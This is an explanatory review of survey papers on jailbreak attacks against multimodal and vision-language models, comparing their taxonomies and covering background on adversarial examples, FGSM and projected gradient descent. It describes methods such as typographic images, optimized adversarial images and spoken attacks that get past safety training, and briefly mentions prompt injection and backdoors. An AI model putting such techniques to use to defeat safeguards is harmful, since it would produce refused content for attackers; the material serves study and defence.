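# Surveys of jailbreak attacks on multimodal and vision-language models

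## What is a jailbreak through an image or a sound?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, produce something it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. The jailbreaks that spread on social media after ChatGPT came out in late 2022 were typed text. In 2023 the big chatbots began to accept images, and later speech, and researchers found that an image or a recording could also jailbreak a model. A multimodal model takes images, sound or video as well as text. Most of the research is on vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Newer models are still vulnerable. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that every model it tested did much worse under attack than on standard safety benchmarks, with both text and images. At least a dozen review papers since 2023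 have tried to organize the attacks.

### From pixels to an answer

A user might show a vision-language model a photograph of a dog on a lawn and ask what animal it is. In most of these models, the photograph passes through three parts: an encoder, a connecting piece, and a language model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill et al., 2026) describes a system in which the parts are easy to tell apart, because the encoder and language model were already finished and only the piece between them was trained.

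The encoder, with about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), turns each small patch of the photograph into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for what the patch contains. A connector of 50 million parameters converts each of these vectors into one of the kind that the language model uses for words. The language model, a text-only system of 743 billion parameters named GLM-5.2, takes the converted vectors and the words of the question as one sequence and writes its answer. As a formula:

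$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [\,P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big)$$

Here x is the image, q is the question, and a is the answer. E is the encoder, P is the connector, and f is the language model. The function emb looks up the vector for each word, and the semicolon joins the two sequences end to end.

The language model receives an image as a sequence of vectors, not pixels, and processes them like words, though they need not correspond to any words. Lee and colleagues compared the average image vector with the average text vector by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine was 0.02 at the language model's input and 0.91 by layer 77 of 78, so the layers gradually bring the two together. But a simple classifier could already distinguish object from background in the connector's output, scoring 0.96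 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. This means much of the image's content is settled before the language model processes it. Anyone who can disturb the encoder can misrepresent an image to the language model without changing the language model itself.

The sizes of these parts have changed more than the overall design. LLaVA, an early open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), used a single matrix as its connector. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a small two-layer network, with extra connectors that carry information from three depths of the encoder into the first layers of the language model. The team trained the connector alone first, then all three parts together. It trained its later Qwen3.5 family on mixed text, images and video from the start, instead of following the usual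 practice of adding vision to a finished text model, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), a paper on search models that use Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 still uses a vision encoder to turn the image into vectors that join the text input.

For sound, an audio encoder replaces the vision encoder. Some systems first transcribe the recording with a separate program. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lists this as the alternative to a trained connector.

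### Why safety training is mostly about text

In pretraining, a language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This does not teach it to refuse requests, so developers train it further on judgements of its answers, made by people or another AI. The part of this further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests is called safety training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls the things a model should refuse "restricted behaviors", which include misinformation, leaking personal data and helping with crime.

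Most safety training uses text because the language model usually came first. By the time someone attaches an encoder, the model already refuses typed requests, and developers' existing collections of harmful requests are in writing. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety document for GPT-4 with image input, describes how the company adapted a text-only set of harmful requests to include images. OpenAI had GPT-4 pick out the most harmful phrases and replaced them with pictures, such as a knife for the word "kill". After further training that included this material, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in the company's own tests.

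Refusals that a model learned from text partly carry over to other inputs. OpenAI tested this on GPT-4o, which listens and speaks, by having a speech program read its written safety tests aloud. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the share of acceptable answers was 0.95 for text and 0.93 for audio, but the tests were not designed to exploit the audio channel. Early open models did worse with a much simpler change. In *MMJ-Bench*, Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024) sent 200 harmful requests to six of them, and attaching a blank image raised the average share of harmful answers from 29% to 45%, according to one of the study's two judges. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) calls this loss "safety degradation" and links it to the distance between image vectors and text vectors, though the link is still a hypothesis.

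Wei and colleagues give a more general explanation, which they call mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a far wider range of material than safety training, so a model learns abilities that safety training doesn't cover, and it may not refuse a request that uses one of them. They tested this only on text. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), an early survey, applied the idea to multimodal models.

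Newer models have closed part of the gap. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them, and half refused more than 90% of openly harmful typed requests, whatever image accompanied the text. The paper also tested prompts that put the harmful content in the image, with a neutral typed request for the steps of the activity shown. Depending on the model, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% when the image showed a harmful scene, and from 61% to 100% when it contained the harmful request as written words. All ten models refused the written words more often than the scenes, so they seem to refuse harmful requests more readily when they can read them. Developers had released four of the ten as natively multimodal, so adding the image encoder late cannot be the whole explanation.

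### Jailbreaks and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model err. Researchers were studying these in image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows, ten years before anyone jailbroke a chatbot with a photograph. Wei and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from adversarial examples because a jailbreak has to use a model's unsafe capabilities to draw out forbidden output, rather than cause just any error.

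If invisible changes to a photograph of a dog make a model classify it as a bus, the photograph is an adversarial example but not a jailbreak. A photograph of a harmful request written on paper may well be a jailbreak without being an adversarial example, because nobody has altered its pixels. An image is both if someone has computed its pixels to make the model answer a harmful request.

Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write both aims as the same kind of search. The attacker looks for a change δ to an input X and must keep it within a limit ε, the perturbation budget. In the commonest version ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel or sound sample. For an ordinary adversarial example, the attacker maximizes the loss L, which measures how far the output of the model F strays from the right answer Y:

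$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(F(X+\delta),\, Y\big)$$

For a jailbreak, the attacker maximizes the probability that the output contains harmful content C:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; P\big(C \in F(X+\delta)\big)$$

The formulation with a budget on δ comes directly from work on classifiers, with only the goal changed. Liu, Cui and colleagues instead have the attacker maximize a harm score for the output while keeping the input's score for obvious toxicity below a threshold, so that the input gets past a filter. They also call this threshold ε, but here it limits toxicity rather than the size of δ. Their formulation looks more like a problem in content moderation. It doesn't limit how far the input departs from an original, so it also covers attacks that start without one.

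### Routes, access and success

To make an optimized image, an attacker runs a computation that adjusts the pixels step by step until the model is more likely to produce the output they want. To a person, the image may look like an ordinary photograph or noise. Weng and colleagues classify such images as a variant of the standard attacks on vision models.

Other attackers use pictures that a person would understand too. In a typographic attack, the image contains the harmful request as readable words. The image may instead show a scene that supplies the harmful part while the typed question looks harmless. OpenAI was already testing for this in 2023, using screenshots of known text jailbreaks.

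Attackers can use both approaches with sound, either speaking a request that any listener would understand or adding a computed disturbance to a recording. They can also vary the language or accent, because safety training may not cover them all evenly. There is much less research on sound than on images. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio.

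An attacker's options also depend on their access to the model. White-box access means having the whole model, including its parameters and the gradients that show how each pixel affects the output. Black-box access means seeing only the inputs and outputs, as a chatbot's customers do. Grey-box access lies between the two, and in this field it often means having the encoder. Such access is plausible because developers reuse one another's encoders. Qwen, for example, started from SigLIP-2, which anyone can download and study, although the public copy became less representative of Qwen's encoder once the team trained its own copy further. Jain and colleagues count 36 black-box studies among their 65, along with 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 that mix access levels.

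The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. If 90 out of 200 requests get harmful answers, the rate is 45%. The judge is often another language model, and the criteria for success vary. Wei and colleagues counted any answer that addressed the harmful request, even if it was inaccurate. A rate means little unless the judge is named, because two judges can give very different results. For one typographic attack, Weng and colleagues got an average rate of 52% with one judge and 25% with the other.

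The same papers also discuss two related threats. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model handles for a user, such as a web page or a photograph, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. OpenAI tests this separately from jailbreaks in its system card for GPT-5.6 (2026). In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants a trigger during training that can later switch on behaviour the attacker has chosen.

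### What a survey is for

A survey paper collects the studies in a field, sorts them and points out gaps, usually without new experiments. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), for example, divides its material into attacks, defences and evaluation, while Jain and colleagues review 88 works and group the attacks by what the attacker wants. Many readers will use a survey in place of the papers behind it, and they may never hear of what it leaves out.

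A survey of multimodal jailbreaks could leave out earlier robustness research, the work on adversarial examples in image and speech models from 2013 to 2022. Jain and colleagues cite some of this research when they attribute the jailbreaks partly to weaknesses that encoders inherit from the image and audio models they came from. But their selection rules exclude attacks on models that handle a single kind of input, and so exclude most of that research. Whether surveys build on the earlier findings or treat the attacks as new matters to anyone defending a multimodal model, because the earlier work includes years of failed defences. Knowing about those failures could help defenders avoid repeating some of them, provided the attacks are similar enough for the old results to hold.

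## Which surveys exist, and how do they sort the attacks?

*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues) is the oldest of the surveys. It appeared in October 2023, four months after Xiangyu Qi and colleagues posted one of the first jailbreaks that used an optimized image. According to *JailbreakZoo* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the 2023 survey covers text-only attacks, multimodal attacks, and attacks on complex systems such as federated learning, in which many devices train one model together. *JailbreakZoo* also surveys text and multimodal jailbreaks, with a long section on each.

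Two surveys of image inputs came out in 2024. *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Text*, by Xin Liu and colleagues, appeared at the conference IJCAI, and *Unbridled Icarus*, by Fan and colleagues, appeared as a preprint, before peer review. In *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) find Xin Liu's survey concise but short on analysis, and think Fan's covers attacks through text too little.

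Other surveys from 2024 had a broader scope. *From LLMs to MLLMs* compares multimodal jailbreaks with the better-studied text jailbreaks. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Daizong Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) includes threats other than jailbreaks, such as poisoned training data. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Xuannan Liu and colleagues, 2024) also covers models that produce images, video or sound.

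Ye and colleagues published a survey in 2025 and also ran their own safety tests on a new model, DeepSeek's Janus-Pro. Jiang, Wang and colleagues published *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* the same year. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* appeared as a preprint in January 2026, and the journal TMLR published the survey by Jain and colleagues, also in 2026.

Several of these surveys claim to be the first of their kind, and they don't always take account of one another. Daizong Liu and colleagues present theirs as the first comprehensive overview of attacks on vision-language models, and Xuannan Liu and colleagues claim the first unified framework across kinds of input and output. Jiang and colleagues justify a new survey by saying that earlier ones mostly dealt with images and text, but their comparison table omits Xuannan Liu's survey, which already covered sound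 and video. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* has a table of nine earlier works that lists only *JailbreakZoo* as covering vision-language models. The table doesn't list *JailbreakZoo* as covering evaluation methods, although that survey has a section on evaluation for each kind of model.

The surveys are hard to compare by size. Jain and colleagues state a total, but for most of the others the best available figure is a count of table entries or of the works under a heading.

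| Survey | Year and venue | Inputs covered | Works | Main sorting principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shayegani and colleagues | 2023, preprint | Text, partly multimodal | – | Text-only, multimodal, complex systems |
| Xin Liu and colleagues | 2024, IJCAI | Images and text | – | Basic categories |
| Fan and colleagues | 2024, preprint | Images and text | – | Attacks through images only |
| *From LLMs to MLLMs* | 2024, EMNLP | Text; images and text | 10 multimodal attacks | Failure of safety training |
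| Jin and colleagues | 2024, preprint | Text; images and text | – | Technique |
| Daizong Liu and colleagues | 2024, preprint | Images and text | 16 works on jailbreaks | Four attack types |
| Xuannan Liu and colleagues | 2024, preprint | Text, images, video, sound | 45 attack entries | Level of the system |
| Ye and colleagues | 2025, preprint | Images and text | 28 attacks on finished models | Training or use, then access |
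| Jiang and colleagues | 2025, preprint | Images, video, audio, speech | About 40 works on attacks | Input type |
| *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* | 2026, preprint | Text; images and text | – | Technique |
| Jain and colleagues | 2026, TMLR | Text, images, video, sound | 88, of which 65 tabulated | Attacker's goal |

### By level of the system

Xuannan Liu and colleagues divide attacks among four levels: input, encoder, generator and output. An attacker at the input level controls only what goes into the model, and may reword a request or put it in another form, such as a picture. At the output level, the attacker also reads the answers and uses them to improve the next attempt. Some attackers do this in conversation. Others, when the model reports how probable each answer was, compare the scores for two slightly different inputs to estimate which direction of change helps.

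The encoder and generator levels require access to the model's inner parts. With the encoder E alone, an attacker can look for an input whose vector points the same way as the vector of some harmful material:

$$\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} \; \cos\big(E(x_{\text{adv}}),\, E(x_{\text{mal}})\big)$$

Here x_adv is the attacker's input and x_mal is the harmful material it should resemble. An attacker with the whole model can aim at the answer directly, by choosing a target answer made of the words y₁ to yₘ and searching for the input that makes those words most probable:

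$$\min_{x_{\text{adv}}} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p\,(y_i \mid x_{\text{adv}})$$

"Generator" is a confusing name for this level. A footnote explains that it means the entire model, so it includes the encoder.

The survey by Xuannan Liu and colleagues has a table of 45 attacks, with 15 at the input level, 12 at the output level, 5 at the encoder level and 13 at the generator level. Every encoder entry is grey-box, every generator entry is white-box, and the rest are black-box. The levels therefore mostly restate how much access the attacker had, though they also separate black-box attackers who learn from the model's answers from those who don't. A company that keeps its model private can see that 13 of the attacks need access it doesn't give, although an image made on another model might still work on the company's. The survey sorts defences by the same four levels, so a reader can look up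 what a defender might do at the point where an attack operates.

Attacks with several components fit less well. HADES, by Yifan Li and colleagues, combines written words, a generated harmful picture and computed noise in one image. The table lists it as a generator-level attack because of the noise, while the text also lists it among the input-level typographic attacks. A reader who used only the table would not learn that the image contains readable words.

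Only 21 of the 45 entries concern models that take images and text and answer in text. Another 20 are attacks on image generators that use only text prompts, and 2 concern sound.

Xuannan Liu and colleagues call some input-level attacks "transfer injection", meaning that they move harmful text into another kind of input, such as by writing it in a picture. These attacks don't need a second model. The term is easy to misread because "transfer" elsewhere in the field usually means that an adversarial example made on one model also works on another. Ye and colleagues use "transfer-based" in that sense, and *JailbreakZoo* has a class for it called "proxy model transfer".

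### By failure of safety training

*From LLMs to MLLMs* sorts attacks by why they succeed, using mismatched generalization and competing objectives, the two explanations that Wei and colleagues proposed for text models. Objectives compete because developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can use the first aim to override the second, for instance by instructing the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase.

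The survey lists three techniques from text jailbreaks that create competing objectives:

- rules about how to answer, which make a refusal harder ("behaviour restriction")
- imaginary settings in which harmful content seems acceptable ("context virtualization")
- a demanding side task that comes before the harmful request ("attention distraction")

It divides mismatched generalization into domain transfer, which converts a request into a form such as a rare language or an encoding, and obfuscation, which adds noise to make the request harder to recognize.

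The survey's categories apply to any kind of input, so it can identify text techniques that nobody had yet tried with images. It lists an image version of behaviour restriction but none of context virtualization or attention distraction, and suggests that researchers try instructional videos and jigsaw puzzles. Distraction later worked in a 2025 attack, described by Jain and colleagues, that splits up a harmful request and surrounds it with visual distractions. The other three schemes point less directly to attacks that might come next.

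It is harder to understand why *From LLMs to MLLMs* leaves context virtualization blank for multimodal models. The survey counts role-play as context virtualization for text models, and its introduction cites Visual-RolePlay, a 2024 attack that shows the model a picture of a dangerous character and tells it to play the part. By the survey's own definitions, Visual-RolePlay belongs in that category.

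Placing an attack in this scheme requires knowing why it works. The reason is fairly clear for a picture of written words, which safety training may not have covered. It is less clear for computed noise, which the survey classes as obfuscation because it compares the noise to stray characters inserted into a sensitive word. Stray characters hide the word from a filter, but Qi's optimized image doesn't hide the request, because the harmful instruction can arrive separately as ordinary text. Calling the image obfuscation assumes an explanation that the survey doesn't test.

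### By input type

Jiang and colleagues give images, video, audio and speech a section each, which makes the field's uneven coverage obvious. They discuss 25 works on attacks through images, 8 on video, 5 on audio and 3 on speech, with one dataset appearing under both video and audio. Someone who runs a voice assistant can go straight to the relevant sections.

Within each section, the principle for sorting attacks changes. For images, Jiang and colleagues first divide attacks into those that cause errors, jailbreaks, and attacks on training data. For video, they have one group for attacks that disturb the sequence of frames and another for attacks on self-driving cars, so the first is defined by technique and the second by setting. The distinction between audio and speech is also hard to follow. BadRobot, which jailbreaks robots through spoken commands, is under audio, while a spoken role-play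 attack on GPT-4o is under speech.

Jain and colleagues object in general to sorting attacks by type of input. They argue that it separates related attacks, because the same attack can work through several kinds of input. The survey by Jiang and colleagues has this problem. Its section on speech describes jailbreaks by projected gradient descent, which attackers also use to compute images, but the image attacks are three sections earlier and the survey doesn't link the two. A reader interested in speech could easily miss the larger literature on using the same method with images.

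The objection is weaker where the input does change the attack. An attacker using video can spread harmful cues over many frames, and Jain and colleagues report that this gets past defences that work on single images.

### By the attacker's goal

Jain and colleagues sort attacks into four families. Integrity attacks make a model give wrong answers, safety attacks are the jailbreaks, control attacks make a model follow someone else's instructions, and poisoning attacks tamper with its training. Of the 65 works in their main table, 20 are integrity attacks, 21 safety, 14 control and 11 poisoning. The total is 66 because ImgTrojan, which uses poisoned training data to make a jailbreak possible, counts in two families. They label access to the model separately.

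Jain and colleagues separate jailbreaks from ordinary adversarial examples, but *JailbreakZoo* does not. The *JailbreakZoo* class of "prompt-image perturbation injection jailbreaks" includes a study by Zhao and colleagues, who altered images so that models gave a response the attacker chose. Jain and colleagues put that study in the integrity family, because a model can describe a picture wrongly without producing forbidden content. Anyone using *JailbreakZoo* to judge how often optimized images defeat safety training would therefore count some experiments that didn't test safety training.

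Sorting attacks by goal doesn't show how they work. An image of computed noise and an image of plainly written words both belong to the safety family, but a defence that smooths away noise may have no effect on the words. Jain and colleagues try to make up for this with a second analysis that traces each attack to weaknesses in the model, such as poor alignment between image and text vectors. They also divide the safety family into three groups. "Unimodal surfaces" are attacks through a single kind of input, "multimodal composites" spread the harmful intent over several, and "universal triggers" are reusable inputs that work with many different requests. These groups overlap, since a reusable trigger can be a single image.

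Jain and colleagues set out their selection rules in full. They searched the Semantic Scholar database, with extra searches for attacks through audio. To qualify, a work had to:

- test an attack on a model that takes at least two kinds of input and has a language model at its core
- involve an attacker who deliberately causes the failure
- have passed peer review at a recognized journal or conference
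- be in English

An attack that uses only one kind of input could still qualify if someone had tested it on a multimodal model. Preprints, opinion pieces and studies of accidental failures were ineligible.

Of the 88 works that qualified, 23 are on defences and the other 65 are in the table. Only 4 of those 65 deal specifically with video. Two of the 9 works on audio, DolphinAttack (a 2017 study of inaudible voice commands) and a 2018 study by Carlini and Wagner, seem not to meet the criteria for inclusion. Both predate multimodal chatbots by years, and Jain and colleagues describe them as prior work on acoustic models.

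The access labels are also inconsistent. Jain and colleagues list *Jailbreak in Pieces*, an attack that uses only the encoder, as grey-box in one table and black-box in another. The survey includes so few grey-box works that reclassifying even one noticeably changes the breakdown by access level.

Excluding preprints makes the evidence more reliable but delays the survey's coverage of new attacks, since many first appear as preprints. In late 2024, 23 of the 45 entries in the table by Xuannan Liu and colleagues were preprints, including both attacks through sound, so a peer-review rule at that time would have removed about half of the table and everything on audio. Some of those papers later passed review, and Jain and colleagues include several of them, though their reference list doesn't always show that the papers were reviewed. For example, it cites Qi's paper as a 2023 preprint, although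 the conference AAAI published it in 2024.

### One image, seven surveys

The surveys disagree considerably about how to classify an attack by Qi and colleagues, who used a model's gradients to compute a single image that led the model to comply with many different harmful requests. FigStep, published by Gong and colleagues later in 2023, is a useful comparison because it needs no such computation and presents the request as written words in a picture. Seven of the surveys classify the two attacks as follows.

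| Survey | Qi's optimized image | FigStep |
|---|---|---|
| Xuannan Liu and colleagues | White-box, generator level | Black-box, input level, "transfer injection" |
| *From LLMs to MLLMs* | Model as black box, obfuscation | Model as black box, domain transfer |
| Jiang and colleagues | Image, "Jailbreak in Training-Phase" | Image, prompt manipulation |
| Jain and colleagues | White-box, safety; "multimodal composite" in the text, "unimodal surface" in a table | Black-box, safety |
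| Ye and colleagues | White-box attack on a finished model, through images alone | Black-box attack on a finished model, typography |
| Daizong Liu and colleagues | Jailbreak by perturbation, and also multimodal prompt injection | Jailbreak by prompt manipulation, and also unimodal prompt injection |
| Jin and colleagues | Prompt-image perturbation | Prompt-to-image injection |

The surveys largely agree on how to classify FigStep. Their labels differ, but most describe harmful text placed in an image, and every survey that records the attacker's access classifies FigStep as black-box. The surveys agree much less on how to classify attacks that use optimized images.

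*From LLMs to MLLMs* contradicts itself about how much access to the model an attack needs. It divides all attacks into parametric ones, which use the model's weights or output scores, and non-parametric ones, which treat the model as a black box and work through the meaning of the input. It classes Qi's image as non-parametric, while noting that such images come from gradient-based optimization. But an attacker needs the weights to compute those gradients, and the noise has no meaning that a person could read. Of the nine multimodal works in the non-parametric class, Xuannan Liu and colleagues label six white-box and one grey-box. Only FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, a collection of test images, are black-box in both surveys. *From LLMs to MLLMs* also counts a well-known gradient-based method for computing text suffixes as non-parametric. In practice the survey seems to separate attacks on the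 input from attacks on training or on the way the model generates its answer, which is a reasonable distinction but doesn't depend on the attacker's access to the model.

Jiang and colleagues make a different mistake by classifying two attacks, Qi's image and HADES, as "Jailbreak in Training-Phase", although neither touches the model's training. They are the only two attacks in that group. In both, the attacker computes an image and shows it to a finished model, which is why Ye and colleagues list them as attacks at the time of use. Jiang and colleagues describe HADES as a study of adversarial examples in training data, which may explain the error. They put ImgTrojan, which does plant poisoned pictures in the training data, in their group for inconsistencies between images and text.

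The groups in the survey by Jain and colleagues overlap, which makes Qi's image hard to classify. They describe it in the text as a multimodal composite but list it under unimodal surfaces in a later table. Both placements are defensible, because Qi and colleagues altered only the image, but the model reads it together with a typed request. The image would also fit the third group, universal triggers, since Jain and colleagues note that a single image of this kind can serve as a broadly effective jailbreak.

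Daizong Liu and colleagues avoid the choice by listing both attacks twice. They define prompt injection as putting harmful instructions into a text or image prompt, sometimes to cause a jailbreak. Under that definition, almost any jailbreak through an image is also prompt injection. This blurs the useful distinction between attacks where the user is the attacker, as in those by Qi and Gong, and attacks where the user is the victim.

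Labels can also change meaning when one survey borrows them from another. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* adopts the three classes that *JailbreakZoo* uses for vision-language models. In *JailbreakZoo*, prompt-to-image injection means that the attacker turns harmful text into a picture and feeds the picture to the model. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* uses nearly the same label for text prompts designed to make the model produce unintended images. The image is now the output instead of the input, so FigStep, the main example in the older survey, no longer fits the definition.

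These errors could mislead developers defending a model. A developer who relied on Jiang and colleagues might try to stop optimized images by cleaning the training data, which wouldn't work because the attack begins after training. *From LLMs to MLLMs* might lead a developer to conclude that anyone with a chatbot account could compute such an image on the chatbot itself, but Qi and colleagues needed gradients from a model whose weights they could access.

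## What was known about fooling image classifiers before 2023?

The gradient methods that Qi and colleagues used to compute their image came from research on image classifiers. A classifier scores each of its possible labels, such as "dog" or "bus", and picks the one with the highest score. Between 2013 and 2019, researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier pick almost any label, and they developed fast ways to compute them. They also proposed two main explanations of why this works, but neither is fully settled.

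### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. One would expect a network that recognizes objects well to ignore changes too small to see. To test this, they looked for the smallest change r that would make a classifier f give an image x a label l of their own choosing:

$$\min_r \; \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

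Here ‖r‖₂ is the size of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The last condition keeps each of the m pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The exact minimum is hard to find when the classifier is a neural network, so they used an approximate search that balanced the size of the change against the classifier's loss for the label l.

The search worked on every image and every network tested. AlexNet, one of those networks and then among the best image classifiers, labeled a range of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than 2 of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary digital image.

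Random changes to an image reduce a classifier's accuracy far less than adversarial changes, which are chosen to cause errors, even when the random changes are much larger. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but accuracy was still 51%.

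Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change in its input. The limits for the eight main layers multiply to nearly 800,000. A low enough total would have proved that the network wasn't vulnerable. AlexNet's was far too high for that, although a high limit doesn't prove that a network is vulnerable.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare but spread densely among ordinary images, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers. It also reported that a simple linear classifier, with no hidden layers, was about as easy to fool as two networks that had them. The average distortion needed was 0.062 for the linear classifier, and 0.058 and 0.065 for the networks. This result didn't fit the common explanation that deep networks were easy to fool because they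 were complex.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. They also changed the attacker's problem. Instead of looking for the smallest change that works, they fixed a limit ε and looked for the most damaging change within it. In the untargeted version, the attacker wants any wrong label and maximizes the loss L for the right label y, as in the earlier formula for ordinary adversarial examples. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t solves the targeted version:

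$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, t\big)$$

The subscript ∞ means that ε limits the change to each pixel value separately, so all of them may change at once. A jailbreak that uses an optimized image is closer to the targeted problem, with a harmful answer in place of t.

For a linear classifier, the best change is easy to find. The score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, written wᵀx, so a change δ moves it by wᵀδ. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative:

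$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w^\top\delta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

In this formula, n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. A larger image has more values to change, while the limit on each change stays the same. Many changes that are each too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the score.

A deep network has no single set of weights w, but over short distances the gradient of its loss plays the same part. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

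$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

The method takes a single gradient calculation of the kind used in training. With ε at 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make a neural network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but they argued that the test was fair because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the altered digits. They also changed the classification of a photograph by GoogLeNet, a much larger classifier, using an ε equal to the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

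Two further tests supported the linear explanation. In the first, the wrong labels persisted over a wide range as an image moved steadily in the gradient's direction, so adversarial examples weren't confined to tiny pockets. The second used a network that is far from linear because its units respond only to inputs near a particular point. It still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

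### A worked example

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for vision encoders, has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values in total. Suppose that a linear classifier gives each value a weight of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and that ε is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. If the attacker changes every value in the worst direction, the score moves by

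$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 47$$

If the attacker instead chooses the direction of each change at random, most of the changes cancel out. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, so the score typically moves by

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.12$$

The first number is about 388 times the second. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs and doesn't depend on ε or the size of the weights. For a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, it would be only about 55.

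A shift of 47 is very large for this classifier. If the signs of the weights were unrelated to the picture, an unaltered image would typically score below 4. The alterations would therefore affect the score more than the original picture does, even though a person might barely notice them.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that developers usually start training with smaller weights when there are more inputs, at a typical size of about 1/√n for n inputs. In the example, this would make each weight about 0.0026 instead of 0.01. The worst-case shift would fall from 47 to about 12 and the random one from 0.12 to 0.03, so their ratio would stay at 388. The worst-case shift then grows with the square root of the number of inputs instead of the number itself. They proved that this holds for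 most common deep networks before training. In their experiments the growth persisted after training, although a strong enough penalty on large gradients made it disappear.

This is a risk for any model with an image encoder. The calculation doesn't require the score to stand for a label, so an attacker can try to change an encoder's vectors in the same way. Like classifiers, encoders are neural networks with many inputs.

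The example doesn't show that a jailbreak will work, though. An attacker who wants a particular answer has to move many numbers at once, and the best change for one may be wrong for another. Goodfellow and colleagues noted a mild version of this problem in classifiers with several labels, where usually no single change lines up with all the sets of weights. The arithmetic also doesn't show how a language model that can refuse would respond to the altered vectors. And a deep network's gradient changes as the image is altered, so the direction that looks most damaging at the original image may not remain so.

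### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent deals with the changing gradient by recomputing it after every step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard method for testing classifiers. Each step has the form

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

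The small number α is the step size. After each step, the operation Π moves any pixel value that differs from its original by more than ε back to that limit. For a targeted attack, the steps instead reduce the loss for the label t.

The extra steps make a big difference. Mądry and colleagues trained a network without any defence and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with ε set to 8/255.

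| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 95.2% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 32.7% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 4.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 3.5% |

If the network had been linear over this distance, one step would have done as much damage as twenty. The linear explanation is therefore incomplete at this value of ε, though Mądry and colleagues found that the one-step method often came close to the many-step one at smaller values.

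An attacker can also find a damaging change without a lucky starting point. For several images, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points within the budget. The searches ended at very different images, but always with much the same loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attacker who relies only on gradients would do much better than projected gradient descent. For this reason, they trained networks on the images it produced, a defence known as adversarial training.

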